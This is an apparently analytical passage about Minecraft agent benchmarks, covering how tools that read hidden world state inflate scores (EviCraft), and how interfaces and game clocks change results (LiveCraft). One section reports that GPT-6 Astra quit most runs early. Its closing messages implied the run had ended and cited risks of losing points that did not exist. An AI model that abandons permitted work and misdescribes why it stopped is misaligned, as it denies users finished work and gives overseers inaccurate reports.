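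*LiveCraft* (Xie et al.) sets a stricter rule for its basic tools, which show only what is in line of sight. Its macro tools drop this filter, but they also automate much more of the work, so comparing the two sets changes more than the agent's information. *EviCraft* changes the information and keeps the tools the same.

### Evidence closure

Yi and colleagues call an agent system evidence-closed if each of its decisions depends on the world only through evidence that the system holds. The "system" includes the tools as well as the model. Its decisions are the observations it assembles for the model, its answers to the model's queries, the targets and routes its tools choose, and the results they return. The evidence consists of the character's own state (such as its position, health and inventory), any screenshots the model has requested, and a set of records about blocks and creatures.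 At each tick *t*, the records *K* follow from the previous ones:

$$K_t = U(K_{t-1}, \xi_t)$$

Here *ξ* is the latest event, such as a block coming into view, and *U* is the rule for choosing which facts to admit. The update resembles a belief-state update, but it produces records, which may be out of date, rather than probabilities.

An equivalent definition is easier to test. If two worlds have given the agent exactly the same evidence so far, a closed system must have the same probability of making each decision in both. Computer security uses a similar condition to show that a secret cannot influence what an outsider observes.

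The clearest test places the character, with an iron pickaxe, in a closed cobblestone room with walls one block thick. A diamond ore lies outside the room, and its position is the only difference between the test's two worlds. A fixed script, with no language model involved, queries the location of the nearest diamond ore and then calls the tool for collecting it. If the tools use only what the character has observed, the query returns nothing and the character mines nothing in either world. If the character sees the ore beforehand, the same call mines it. If the tools read the loaded state of the world, the character digs out the ore in both worlds, although it has seen nothing that indicates where the ore is.

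A closed system must also make mistakes when its evidence is out of date. In another test, the character sees a sheep, then a wall hides it and the experimenters move it six blocks into a sealed room. A closed tool sends the character to the old position, where it fails to shear the sheep. A tool that reads the loaded state sends the character to the new position, where it succeeds.

Yi and colleagues enforce the rule in software on the game's server, which keeps the records and runs the tools. The model and the programs it writes run in a separate process that can request records and screenshots and call tools, but has no command for reading the world directly. The programs therefore cannot get round the rule, whereas a model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. All twelve scripted cases that Yi and colleagues ran came out as they had specified in advance.

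### Two regimes and one score

The experiments compare two rules, which Yi and colleagues call regimes, for admitting facts. The *perception-grounded* regime admits what the character could see or has touched. At short intervals, the software sends 6,144 rays from the character's eyes in all directions, up to 64 blocks, and records the first solid surface each ray meets and the air in front of it. It deletes any record the character has not observed again within 400 ticks (20 seconds). The *loaded-state* regime admits the whole loaded state, which here reaches four chunks in each direction.

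A grounded sensor that missed visible ore would make the search unfairly hard, so Yi and colleagues compared theirs with a denser sensor that does four times as much work per tick. Their sensor recorded all 104 ore blocks that the denser one first detected within 32 blocks.

Both regimes use the same prompts, tools, worlds and screenshots. Six models play through the same reference agent, writing programs from 46 ready-made abilities. The largest is Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash are mid-sized, and two other Qwen models are smaller. Each model plays ten worlds five times under each regime, for a total of 600 runs.

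In the main task, Survival, the agent starts with nothing and has 72,000 ticks, one hour of game time, to get as far as it can towards an active End portal. Each of the 22 milestones has a value, from 10 points for a log to 300 for the portal. An iron pickaxe is worth 130 points, a diamond 150, a diamond pickaxe 170 and obsidian 180. The score *S(τ)* at tick *τ* is the value of the highest milestone so far, and the final score is its value at the end. A second measure averages the score over the whole run, so that early progress counts:

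$$\text{nAUC} = \frac{1}{300\,T}\int_0^{T} S(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad T = 72{,}000$$

Suppose an agent makes an iron pickaxe at tick 12,000, finds a diamond at tick 48,000 and gets no further. Ignoring the smaller scores before the pickaxe, its average is (130 × 36,000 + 150 × 24,000) / (300 × 72,000), or about 0.38. An agent that had the diamond at tick 12,000 would average about 0.42, although both finish with 150 points.

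### What loaded state adds to the score

Loaded state raised every model's average score:

| Model | Final score, grounded | Final score, loaded state | Difference | Time average, grounded | Time average, loaded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | +43.6 | 0.431 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | +37.2 | 0.398 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | +40.0 | 0.392 | 0.509 |
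| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | +32.2 | 0.382 | 0.483 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | +35.8 | 0.351 | 0.439 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | +10.0 | 0.138 | 0.152 |

A diamond pickaxe scores 40 points more than an iron pickaxe. Every model except the smallest gained points in all ten worlds. The smallest gained little because it seldom got far enough to use the information. Only two of its 50 loaded-state runs produced an iron pickaxe.

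Whether a model was grounded or had loaded state mattered more than the choice among the stronger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the mid-sized models by 15 to 18 points when all were grounded, but each mid-sized model with loaded state beat the grounded Kimi by 14 to 23 points. If one research group published the grounded Kimi result and another published a mid-sized model's loaded-state result, without describing their tools, readers would conclude that the weaker model was the better player.

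The mid-sized models lose most of their points between the iron pickaxe and the diamond. When grounded, they made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs but reached the diamond in only 32% to 40%, and obsidian in at most 4%. With loaded state, they reached the diamond in 76% to 94%. Iron is also underground, but it is common and often exposed in caves, so an agent can find it without a systematic search.

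Lack of time explains little of this. In a typical grounded run, a mid-sized model had its iron pickaxe with more than 52,000 of the 72,000 ticks left. Doubling the time for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash raised its diamond rate from 32% to 46% and its score by 7.4 points, but it still scored about 30 points lower than in its loaded-state runs, which were half as long.

Kimi K3.1 Pro got past this obstacle more often, getting a diamond in 72% of its grounded runs, but it reached obsidian in only 12% of them and never entered the Nether. With loaded state, it reached obsidian in 82% of runs and the Nether in 52%.

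### Single stages and human players

A full run cannot show whether an agent is bad at finding obsidian or simply arrived too late to look for it. Yi and colleagues therefore cut the chain into eleven stages and started the agent at each one with the equipment it needed, in a single world, 30 times per regime. On the five stages with nothing hidden to find, such as making a wooden pickaxe or building a portal from supplied obsidian, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts when grounded and 149 of 150 with loaded state. The other six stages came out very differently. The table gives successes out of 30:

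| Stage | DeepSeek, grounded | DeepSeek, loaded state | GLM, grounded | GLM, loaded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 15 | 30 | 17 | 27 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 11 | 30 | 9 | 28 |
| Obsidian | 8 | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Nether fortress | 7 | 23 | 1 | 19 |
| Blaze powder | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| End portal | 0 | 23 | 0 | 10 |

The blaze powder stage begins inside a fortress, so the agent has little to search for and mainly has to fight. Loaded state helped only slightly there, and almost every failed attempt ended in death. In the other five stages, most of the grounded DeepSeek agent's failures were timeouts. It travelled a median of 163 blocks in the diamond stage, compared with 66 with loaded state. Searching also exposed it to danger. It died in 19 of 30 attempts to find a fortress, compared with seven with loaded state. The End portal stage supplies the materials for eyes of ender, yet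 neither grounded agent lit the portal in 20 minutes of game time.

Yi and colleagues tested whether people could find a diamond in the allotted 15 minutes from grounded evidence alone. They recruited 30 volunteers who knew the basic rules of Minecraft. Each played the diamond stage once, without a practice run, using the same abilities and grounded records as DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. Of the volunteers, 22 succeeded, while the model succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts. The evidence was therefore sufficient, and the model made poorer use of it.

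The comparison was not quite equal, because the volunteers saw the records as a three-dimensional picture with coordinates, while the model received them as structured data. The picture may explain part of the volunteers' lead, since people are good at judging where unexplored rock lies when they can see a cave. Giving the model the same picture would help show how much of the lead comes from the format.

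### Why the line of sight matters and range does not

The two regimes differ in three ways: whether rock blocks the view, how far the agent's knowledge reaches, and how long it lasts. Yi and colleagues changed these one at a time and computed how much of the gap between the regimes each change closed:

$$R = \frac{Y_{\text{changed}} - Y_{\text{grounded}}}{Y_{\text{loaded}} - Y_{\text{grounded}}}$$

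In this formula, *Y* is the average final score. The results for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash were:

| Condition | Final score | Share of gap closed | Runs reaching the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 139.6 | 0% | 32% |
| Grounded, but never forgets a block | 140.6 | 3% | 38% |
| Grounded, but sees through rock | 174.2 | 93% | 86% |
| Grounded, except inside tools | 165.6 | 70% | 80% |
| The same, with the tunnelling tool's search for ore also grounded | 157.4 | 48% | 62% |
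| Loaded state from two chunks away instead of four | 178.8 | 105% | 92% |
| Loaded state | 176.8 | 100% | 90% |

Letting the agent see through rock, while keeping its 64-block range and short memory, closed nearly the whole gap (96% of it for GLM 5.3 Flash). So the advantage of loaded state comes almost entirely from revealing occluded blocks.

A tool's range matters little because it needs to find only one ore, and the nearest is usually close. Limiting access to the loaded state to within 32 blocks of the character, the reach of Voyager's tools, preserved 98% of the advantage. In *MineNPC-Task*, Doss and colleagues forbid scans beyond the loaded chunks, but this rule restricts an agent very little, because one that can detect ore through rock gains almost nothing from looking further.

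Memory matters little because an agent that has just seen diamond ore can dig it out within seconds, and memory can't help it find ore it has never seen. However, when the software deleted records after only 80 ticks (four seconds), the score fell by 13.6 points.

Unlimited memory added only one point, well within the margin of error. This is more surprising, because a record of where it has already dug should keep an agent from digging there again. Either these agents made little use of the record, or they rarely returned to the same rock.

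Letting only the tools read the loaded state also had a large effect. In this condition, the model's observations and the answers to its queries contained only what it had perceived. This closed 70% of the gap for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash (95% interval 48% to 92%) and 98% for GLM 5.3 Flash (81% to 121%). The estimates are imprecise, but both intervals exclude a small contribution from the tools.

Much of the leaked information came from one tool, which is supposed to dig a tunnel until it comes across a given kind of block. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash called it 851 times, and 737 of these calls returned a target's coordinates before the character had broken any blocks, so the model only had to go there. When Yi and colleagues grounded this search alone, the share of the gap that the tools closed fell from 70% to 48%.

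These results suggest that restricting what the model sees and asks, as *ADAM* and *MP5* do, leaves most of the tools' help in place. They do not show how much those two systems gained, because their tools differ in range and function from the ones tested. MP5's five-block grid, for example, reveals much less than a tool that reads whole chunks.

### Gains in a broader task

If loaded state helps by revealing hidden resources, it should help most with items that depend on them. Yi and colleagues tested this with a second task, Discovery, in which the agent has two hours of game time to collect as many different items as possible in any order. An agent that cannot find diamonds can still make wooden stairs or stone slabs, so one missing resource does not stop it from collecting other items.

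With loaded state, every model except the smallest collected 12% to 37% more kinds of items. The gain was 27% to 93% for items that require ore, deep rock or materials from the Nether, and 52% to 69% for items from creatures or chests. It was only 7% to 15% for surface blocks, and for items made from them the change ranged from a 5% loss to a 20% gain. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash made fewer kinds of stone and wood products with loaded state, perhaps because it spent more of its time on iron tools and other things it could now find.

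How much an open tool distorts a score thus also depends on the task. The distortion is smaller when a benchmark counts different items than when it measures progress along the technology chain. Discovery also separated the three mid-sized models more clearly than Survival did. When grounded, they finished Survival within about three points of each other but collected 69, 94 and 119 kinds of items in Discovery.

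### Limits of the experiment and a reply

The comparison between models uses one reference agent, which has neither Voyager's curriculum nor its growing library of programs. A different design might search better, which would narrow the gap and give a fairer measure of what the tools contribute. Yi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in a second, simpler agent that makes one tool call at a time. In that agent, loaded state added 43.6 points with the reference agent's abilities and 55.2 points with a more basic set of tools. The effect therefore does not depend on the details of the first agent, though Yi and colleagues built both.

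None of the six models is from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Kimi K3.1 Pro found diamonds twice as often as the mid-sized models, so a stronger model might nearly always find them. Even so, it might not close the gap, because Kimi stalled at obsidian and gained more from loaded state than any other model.

Grounded sight in these experiments is also better than a player's. The agent sees in all directions at once, needs no light and always identifies a block correctly. When Yi and colleagues narrowed its view to a cone of 110 degrees, about the width of a screenshot, its score fell by another 12.8 points and it found diamonds in only 10% of runs. The measured gap is therefore probably smaller than it would be for an agent that plays through a camera. The ideal sensor does make failures easier to interpret, because a grounded agent that finds no diamond must have dug in the wrong places or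 too slowly, rather than overlooked or misidentified one in plain view.

The agents also had the information a player would look up. Their instructions listed the depths at which each ore occurs and recommended branch mining, digging side tunnels off a main one at the right depth. They followed the advice, and in Discovery they dug blindly several times more often than agents with loaded state. But they lacked a good way to decide where to dig next and when to give up on an area.

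People who favour program-writing agents can reply that these experiments were not designed to test whether agents can find hidden resources. The Gemini 4 Argon run, for example, tested coding and teamwork, and Faldor and colleagues themselves list Mineflayer's view through rock among its limits. *EviCraft* gives this reply some support, because it shows that much planning and fighting remains after a tool has done the searching. Even with loaded state, the mid-sized models entered the Nether in only 16% to 18% of runs, and knowing where the blazes were rarely kept an agent alive.

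The reply justifies using scores to draw conclusions about coordination and persistence, but not to rank agents that have different tools or to treat a run as evidence of exploration. An experiment can test exploration along with coordination and persistence, since the agents in *EviCraft* also write programs and use semantic tools. Yi and colleagues ask researchers to report which facts their benchmarks allow in each of the three places. This would take a few sentences, and readers could then tell whether "obtained a diamond" includes finding it.

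### The precedent of indoor navigation

Robotics researchers had met a similar problem in simulated houses. In PointGoal navigation, an agent starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point described by its position relative to the start, such as five metres north and three metres west. It has no map. The usual score is "success weighted by path length", or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i, l_i)}$$

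*N* is the number of attempts, *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *l* is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the length of the agent's route. An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5.

In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained agents on this task for 2.5 billion steps, and the best one reached the goal in 99.9% of attempts. These agents had a GPS+Compass sensor, which reports their exact position and heading. An agent with a colour camera and this sensor had an SPL of 0.93, meaning its routes were close to the shortest possible. An agent trained for just as long with only the camera had an SPL of 0.15.

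An agent with this sensor can usually reach its goal without vision. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that received only their position and heading. These agents detected walls by bumping into them and still reached the goal in 95% of attempts in new buildings, but took longer routes. Agents with the same sensor but no memory almost never reached the goal.

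Later studies isolated the cause as *EviCraft* does. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) report that agents' success rate fell from 99.6% to 0.3% when the position sensor was removed and realistic camera and motor errors were added. That comparison changed several things at once. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) kept the errors but restored the sensor, and their agent succeeded in 99.8% of attempts. Nearly all of the difficulty therefore came from the agent not knowing its own position.

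After identifying the problem, researchers made quick progress by training a separate network to estimate the agent's movement from one image to the next, a technique called visual odometry. With it, Zhao and colleagues raised the success rate without the sensor to 71.7%, and Partsey and colleagues to 94%.

Minecraft's loaded state gives an agent more than GPS+Compass does. GPS+Compass gives the agent its own position in a task that already specifies the destination, while the loaded state includes the location of the target the agent is supposed to find. The loaded state is also harder to do without. A robot can work out its own movement from successive camera images, but no image of a tunnel wall shows the diamond behind it. A grounded agent can improve only by choosing better where to dig, and the 22 volunteers who found diamonds from the same evidence show that there is room to do so.

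## How sight, controls and a running clock change the score

Yi and colleagues kept the agent's tools the same and changed only the information available to the tools. Interfaces also differ in whether the agent sees images or reads descriptions, whether it presses keys or calls commands, and whether the game pauses while it decides what to do. Published results usually differ in all three ways at once. In *LiveCraft* (November 2026), Xie and colleagues varied them one at a time, keeping the tasks, models and scoring the same.

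### The tasks and the verifier

The benchmark has 79 tasks. Eight are survival stages that run from the first wood to the dragon, and each begins in a prepared world with the supplies it requires. Another, the mainline, starts the agent empty-handed and gives it ten hours to defeat the dragon. The other 70 are maps that Minecraft players built for one another. They include mazes, escape rooms, combat arenas, block-pushing puzzles, parkour courses (jumping from block to block without falling) and "droppers", in which the player falls down a shaft and must steer into the water at the bottom. The default set, LiveCraft-Lite, has 29 tasks, made up of the eight stages, the mainline and 20 of the maps.

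A separate program, the verifier, reads the game's state and records when the agent meets each condition, such as holding an item or reaching a place. The agent can't see this data. Each stage has 7 to 15 checkpoints, and the score is the percentage the agent passes. On a map, the checkpoints have weights that add up to 100. Apocalyptic, a combat map, gives five points for each wave of monsters the player reaches, up to twenty waves.

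The verifier detects items even in a closed inventory, where the video judge in MCU can miss them. But it counts every checkpoint in a stage equally, regardless of difficulty. In the stage where the agent must find a stronghold, five of the ten checkpoints are for crafting blaze powder and for crafting and throwing eyes of ender. Three of the four systems scored 50 on that stage when they played from the screen in real time, and none of them reached the stronghold.

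Agents keep their points when they die. A death costs them time and a long walk back, but it never lowers the score.

### Three interfaces and two clocks

An agent playing through the screen has two commands. One returns a screenshot, and the other holds keys, moves the camera or clicks, then returns a new screenshot.

The 26 basic tools replace both the screen image and the keyboard controls, with limits close to an ordinary player's. The agent can walk to a point up to 64 blocks away, but the walking tool doesn't dig or build bridges. It can mine one block if that block is visible and within 4.5 blocks. The basic tools also map the terrain the agent has visited and store its written notes, which together serve as a simple substitute for a belief state.

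The macro tools, 48 of them in real time, automate far more. A single command finds a given kind of block, travels there, mines as many as the agent wants and picks them up. While the model thinks, background routines make the character eat, dodge monsters and protect it from falls and fire. The macro tools also reveal blocks hidden from view, which alone raised the stronger models' scores by 32 to 44 points in *EviCraft*.

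Each interface runs in two modes, with a real-time clock and with a paused clock. In real time, the game continues while the model thinks. With the screen interface, this means the character stands still for an average of 14 to 44 seconds between actions, long enough for a monster to kill it. With the paused clock, the game advances only during an action.

Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-flash ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, the company's equivalent program. Each system attempted each task once in each of the six settings, with two hours of real time per stage and two or three per map. The table gives the average score on the eight stages. To solve a stage, a system must pass every checkpoint.

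| Setting | DeepSeek | GLM | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Stages solved, of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, real time | 27.7 | 12.8 | 30.3 | 11.5 | 0 |
| Screen, paused | 21.0 | 21.4 | 38.4 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Basic tools, real time | 48.0 | 35.0 | 51.2 | 28.6 | 4 |
| Basic tools, paused | 70.5 | 45.2 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 14 |
| Macro tools, real time | 95.5 | 94.2 | 98.9 | 80.6 | 25 |
| Macro tools, paused | 95.5 | 83.8 | 94.1 | 87.2 | 22 |

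No system solved any of the 29 default tasks when playing from the screen in real time. The systems earned most of their points early in the game. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek both scored 76.9 on the stage for stone tools and food, but no system scored above 20 on iron tools, diamonds or the Nether, and none scored any points on the End portal or the dragon.

Opus 5.5 scores 30.3, 51.2 or 98.9 in real time, depending on the interface. With macro tools it took an average of 48 turns (model replies) per stage, compared with 188 at the screen. Its near-perfect score with these tools shows that it can choose suitable routines and put them in order. People wrote the routines, which did the digging, route-finding and most of the fighting.

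Opus 5.5 also killed the dragon on the mainline with the macro tools and the paused clock. It passed 73 of the 76 checkpoints, so Xie and colleagues do not count the task as solved. The other 23 mainline runs did not defeat the dragon, including Opus 5.5's run with macro tools in real time, which passed 68 checkpoints. Like the single Gemini run, one kill gives little evidence about the success rate. The macro tools also supply code that Faldor and colleagues' agents had to write.

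### What pausing the game changes

Minecraft keeps running while a model works out its reply, which can take half a minute. Pausing the game raised the scores of three systems by only 4 to 9 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 7, so slowness was probably not the main obstacle when models played from the screen.

Over all the stage runs at the screen, pausing the clock reduced deaths from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time. Much of this difference comes from DeepSeek. Three of its real-time runs reached the limit of 50 deaths, accounting for 150 of its 216 deaths. Without DeepSeek, the rate fell only from about 6.6 to about 5.2, and GLM's rate rose from 5.4 to 11.4. The paused runs contain only 27 deaths in total, so these rates are rough.

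The two-hour limit applies to real time, so it keeps running while the game is paused for the model to think. On average, a real-time run covered 23 to 107 minutes of game time, depending on the system, while a paused run covered only 3 to 19. GLM got three minutes of play per stage, whereas the volunteers in *EviCraft* had 15 minutes for the diamond stage alone. Of the 32 paused runs at the screen, 22 ended because time ran out. Pausing removes the danger of thinking slowly, but it also takes away most of the time for playing.

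Runs at reduced speed help separate the effect of the clock from other causes. At a quarter of normal speed, DeepSeek, GLM and Opus 5.5 had 22 to 30 minutes of game time per run, with only three to four seconds of it passing between calls. They scored 25.0, 22.9 and 34.0, and none solved a stage. They could react quickly enough and had a fair amount of time but still failed when playing from the screen, so something other than the clock must be holding them back.

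The clock matters much more with basic tools. Pausing the game between calls raised every system's stage average, by between 10 points (GLM) and 47 points (Astra), and the number of solved stages rose from 4 to 14. Deaths per stage fell from 25.3 to 1.9 for DeepSeek and from 6.3 to 2.6 for Opus 5.5. This is probably because agents with basic tools can do the work if they stay alive, but in real time the character stands defenceless between calls. With macro tools, background routines protect the character between calls, and pausing made no consistent difference.

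### Replacing the picture and the keys

The basic tools change both what the agent observes and how it acts. To separate these, Xie and colleagues ran the stages with five combinations of the two, all with the paused clock:

| System | Screenshots, keys and mouse | Screenshots plus state as text, keys and mouse | Text only, keys and mouse | Screenshots, tool actions | Text only, tool actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
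| Opus 5.5 | 38.4 | 55.8 | 38.6 | 32.6 | 81.0 |
| Astra | 15.8 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek | 21.0 | 30.7 | 42.2 | 29.8 | 70.5 |
| GLM | 21.4 | 23.7 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 45.2 |

In one setting, the agent gets a few lines of text with each screenshot giving the character's position, direction, health, hunger, inventory and the block it is pointing at. The text raised Opus 5.5's score from 38.4 to 55.8, and with it the model solved the stage for stone tools and food. A human player can get nearly all of these facts by opening the inventory or pressing F3, so the text mostly saves the agent from having to look them up and read them correctly.

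The systems differ in how much the screenshots help them. DeepSeek, GLM and Astra did better when text replaced the screenshots. Opus 5.5 scored the same with text alone as with screenshots alone, and much better with screenshots plus the short readout. It evidently uses information in the screenshots, perhaps the shape of the terrain, that a list of blocks does not convey.

Tool actions by themselves hardly helped. When agents received screenshots, replacing the keyboard and mouse with tool actions raised three systems' scores by 0.2 to 8.8 points and lowered Opus 5.5's by 5.8. When they received text, the same change added 28 points for DeepSeek, 42 for Opus 5.5 and 48 for Astra.

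The effects of text and tool actions therefore do not simply add. For Opus 5.5, text alone raised the score by 0.2 points and tool actions alone lowered it by 5.8, which would predict 32.8 with both, but the actual score was 81.0. A command such as "mine this block" needs an exact target, which an agent can name if it reads coordinates. If it works from a picture, it has to point to a pixel, and if it picks the wrong one, the command reliably does the wrong thing. Exact coordinates are also of limited use to an agent that must still turn the camera by the right number of degrees and hold a key for the right number of ticks. Because the gain depends on having both, the gap can't be divided into points due to sight and points due to controls. GLM is an exception. Text raised its score by 23.7 points and tool actions then added almost nothing, so its remaining failures probably have other causes.

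Two details of the set-up weaken the comparison somewhat. In the runs with screenshots and tool actions, the character is a bot without its own game window, so Xie and colleagues took its pictures through a spectator's camera and drew a strip along the bottom to replace the usual display of health and items. Some of Opus 5.5's loss may come from this unfamiliar picture. The text also contains more information than the picture, because it names every block correctly and gives exact positions. But models also did better with text in Plancraft, where text and picture held the same information, which suggests that they do have difficulty reading pictures.

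Memory may be another obstacle for agents that play from the screen. In real time, their average run earned 13.1 of its 20.6 points in the first quarter of its game time and only 3.5 in the second half. Runs with basic tools gained 12.6 points in the second half. Xie and colleagues read this as a sign that screen agents forget what they have seen, while the basic tools keep a map and notes for the agent. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The early checkpoints in a stage are also the easiest, and an agent that can't control its character well would stall in the same way even with a perfect memory.

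A language model read the records of the failed runs and assigned each a main cause. Among the 224 failed screen-based runs on stages and maps, with both clocks, the most common cause was getting lost (65), followed by stopping early (55) and dying (50). Poor control was the main cause in 29. In one GLM run with the paused clock, the agent died underground, lost its equipment and spent the remaining time looking for the place where it had died. In another, in real time, the agent knew which way the stronghold lay but lost its way among trees after dark. It died 11 times, and even at its closest it was still more than 800 blocks away. The Gemini team also found that calculating the stronghold's location was much quicker than getting there.

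### Survival routines on other maps

On the survival stages, macro tools add 48 to 59 points to what the basic tools achieve in real time. On the 20 default maps, three of the four systems gained less than four points from them:

| Average on the 20 maps, real time | DeepSeek | GLM | Opus 5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 5.9 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Basic tools | 19.0 | 14.7 | 28.4 | 20.5 |
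| Macro tools | 22.3 | 18.5 | 39.6 | 20.9 |

The routines contain knowledge about one activity. A command that collects iron or locates a stronghold is no use in a hedge maze or a sliding-block puzzle. This is the clearest reason not to treat Opus 5.5's 98.9 as a measure of how well it plays Minecraft. With the same commands, it scores 39.6 on tasks the commands were not written for. The basic tools, which only look, walk, mine and place, roughly doubled or tripled the map scores, and this gain is more likely to carry over to a new task.

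Slow thinking matters most on maps that need quick reactions. Xie and colleagues call parkour, droppers and combat "high-frequency" because they demand timed decisions, and the other seven categories "low-frequency". On the 14 low-frequency maps, the four systems' average score rose from 9.6 with the screen to 28.0 with basic tools in real time, and pausing the game didn't raise it further (25.9). On the six high-frequency maps, every real-time setting scored 5 points or less. Pausing raised the score to 11.2 with basic tools and 7.7 with macro tools, but it stayed at 1.9 with the screen. A model that takes 14 seconds to reply can't correct a jump in midair, and general-purpose tools don't make up for that delay.

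These are averages over very few maps, and agents failed for different reasons on each. On Easy Parkour!!!, all four systems scored zero when playing from the screen in real time, because they missed the first jumps over lava. On Apocalyptic, agents had trouble working out the rules. In the runs the researchers inspected, DeepSeek died without fighting, and GLM was killed after it went looking for food. Agents with basic tools scored lower on that map (6.3) than agents playing from the screen (15.0), though the difference is only about two waves of monsters. In the maze map aMAZEing, one agent came within three blocks of the exit button but never pressed it.

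The choice of tasks also affects the overall score. The LiveCraft-Lite score weights all 29 tasks equally, so the 20 maps make up 69% of it. Opus 5.5 with macro tools in real time scores 57.7, but on the survival stages alone it would have scored 98.9. On all 79 tasks at the screen in real time, where maps make up 89% of the total, the four systems scored between 4.0 and 12.4. Opus 5.5 solved three of the 70 maps, and no other system solved any.

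### GPT-6 Astra's early stopping

Astra came last on the default set at the screen, although OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents it as state-of-the-art in using computers. It quit 108 of its 168 runs on stages and maps, after a median of 15 minutes, or 12% of the time allowed, and 63 of those 108 runs scored zero. It quit all 16 of its stage runs at the screen. In real time, it used about 71 turns per stage, while the other systems used 145 to 188.

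Astra's closing messages describe the task as unfinished. It ended its run on the iron stage after 42 of the 120 minutes, then reported that it had mined raw iron but could not make the tools "before the run ended". On a dropper map, it stopped "rather than risk the remaining three lives", although it had no points to lose and dying does not remove points.

The mainline shows how much a running clock can distort a score. With basic tools in real time, Astra stopped 31 minutes into the ten hours and passed 6 of the 76 checkpoints. With the same tools and the paused clock, it played all ten hours and passed 33, within the range of the other three systems. A reader who saw only the first result, 7.9 points, would think the model could barely make stone tools.

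Xie and colleagues conclude that Astra scores low because it stops early, and that it gets as far as the others when it keeps playing. Their data support this for play with the tools but only partly for play with the screen. On the mainline with the screen and the paused clock, Astra also used its full ten hours but scored 15.8, close to GLM (17.1) and DeepSeek (19.7) and far below Opus 5.5 (40.8). On the stages at half speed, Astra's runs covered an average of 32 minutes of game time and Opus 5.5's covered 39, yet Astra scored 15.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 34.5. Astra also acted less often in those runs, with 74 seconds of game time between calls compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. Playing longer would probably have raised Astra's score with the screen, but not to the level of Opus 5.5.

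Astra's habit of leaving stages early also depends on the set-up. In the 141-hour test that the firm Vals AI ran and Tom's Hardware described, Astra kept playing even after it had lost its best items to the creeper. tbreak reports that Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in almost 24 hours, about two of which were active play. It received screenshots and the player's coordinates, and the game paused while it thought. This resembles the LiveCraft setting with screenshots, state as text and a paused clock, in which Astra scored 22.7 on the stages. Portal has a fixed series of rooms, though, so a player rarely has to search a large landscape. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. A lack of reasoning ability therefore does not explain why it leaves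 a Minecraft stage after a quarter of an hour.

Stopping early should count against a model if the test measures whether it gets a job done. But a run that ended after 12% of the allotted time shows almost nothing about whether the model can plan or find its way, so for that purpose its score should be treated as a lower limit. Researchers can serve both purposes by reporting how much of the time each agent used, as Xie and colleagues do, and by adding runs in which the software tells agents to continue if they stop early.

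### Which differences one run per task can support

Xie and colleagues ran each combination of task, system and setting once, in a world with a fixed seed. Every agent faced the same terrain, which makes the interfaces easier to compare. The results still depend partly on chance, because the models' replies and the monsters' behavior vary from run to run.

A difference of less than about ten points between two averages may come from a single lucky or unlucky run. At the screen, DeepSeek averaged 27.7 in real time and 21.0 with the clock paused. Its two scores were identical on seven of the eight stages, so the entire gap comes from the stage for stone tools and food, where it scored 76.9 in real time and 23.1 with the clock paused. Most of Opus 5.5's gain from pausing at the screen also comes from one run, on the iron stage, where its score rose from 13.3 to 53.3.

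By that standard, several differences are too small to rely on. They include Opus 5.5's lead over DeepSeek at the screen in real time (30.3 to 27.7), the effect of pausing at the screen, and the effect of pausing with macro tools, where GLM lost 10 points and Astra gained 7.

The interface has a much larger effect. In real time, the four systems scored 68, 81, 69 and 69 points higher on the stages with macro tools than from the screen. They solved none of 64 stage runs from the screen, 18 with basic tools and 47 with macro tools. If the 64 screen runs were independent, the upper end of a 95% interval for the true solve rate would be about 6%. The runs are not independent, because the same four models play the same eight stages, so the limit should be higher. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 0 and 47. Chance is also unlikely to explain the 43 to 60 points that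 DeepSeek, Opus 5.5 and Astra gained from text and tool actions combined, or the difference between survival stages and maps.

Other design choices affect what the scores mean without adding noise. All four systems ran at medium reasoning effort. More thinking might improve each decision, but it also leaves the character idle for longer in real time and uses up the two hours with the paused clock, so the best setting may differ between clocks. Real-time scores also depend on how quickly the provider returns an answer, so the same model could score higher next year on faster hardware.

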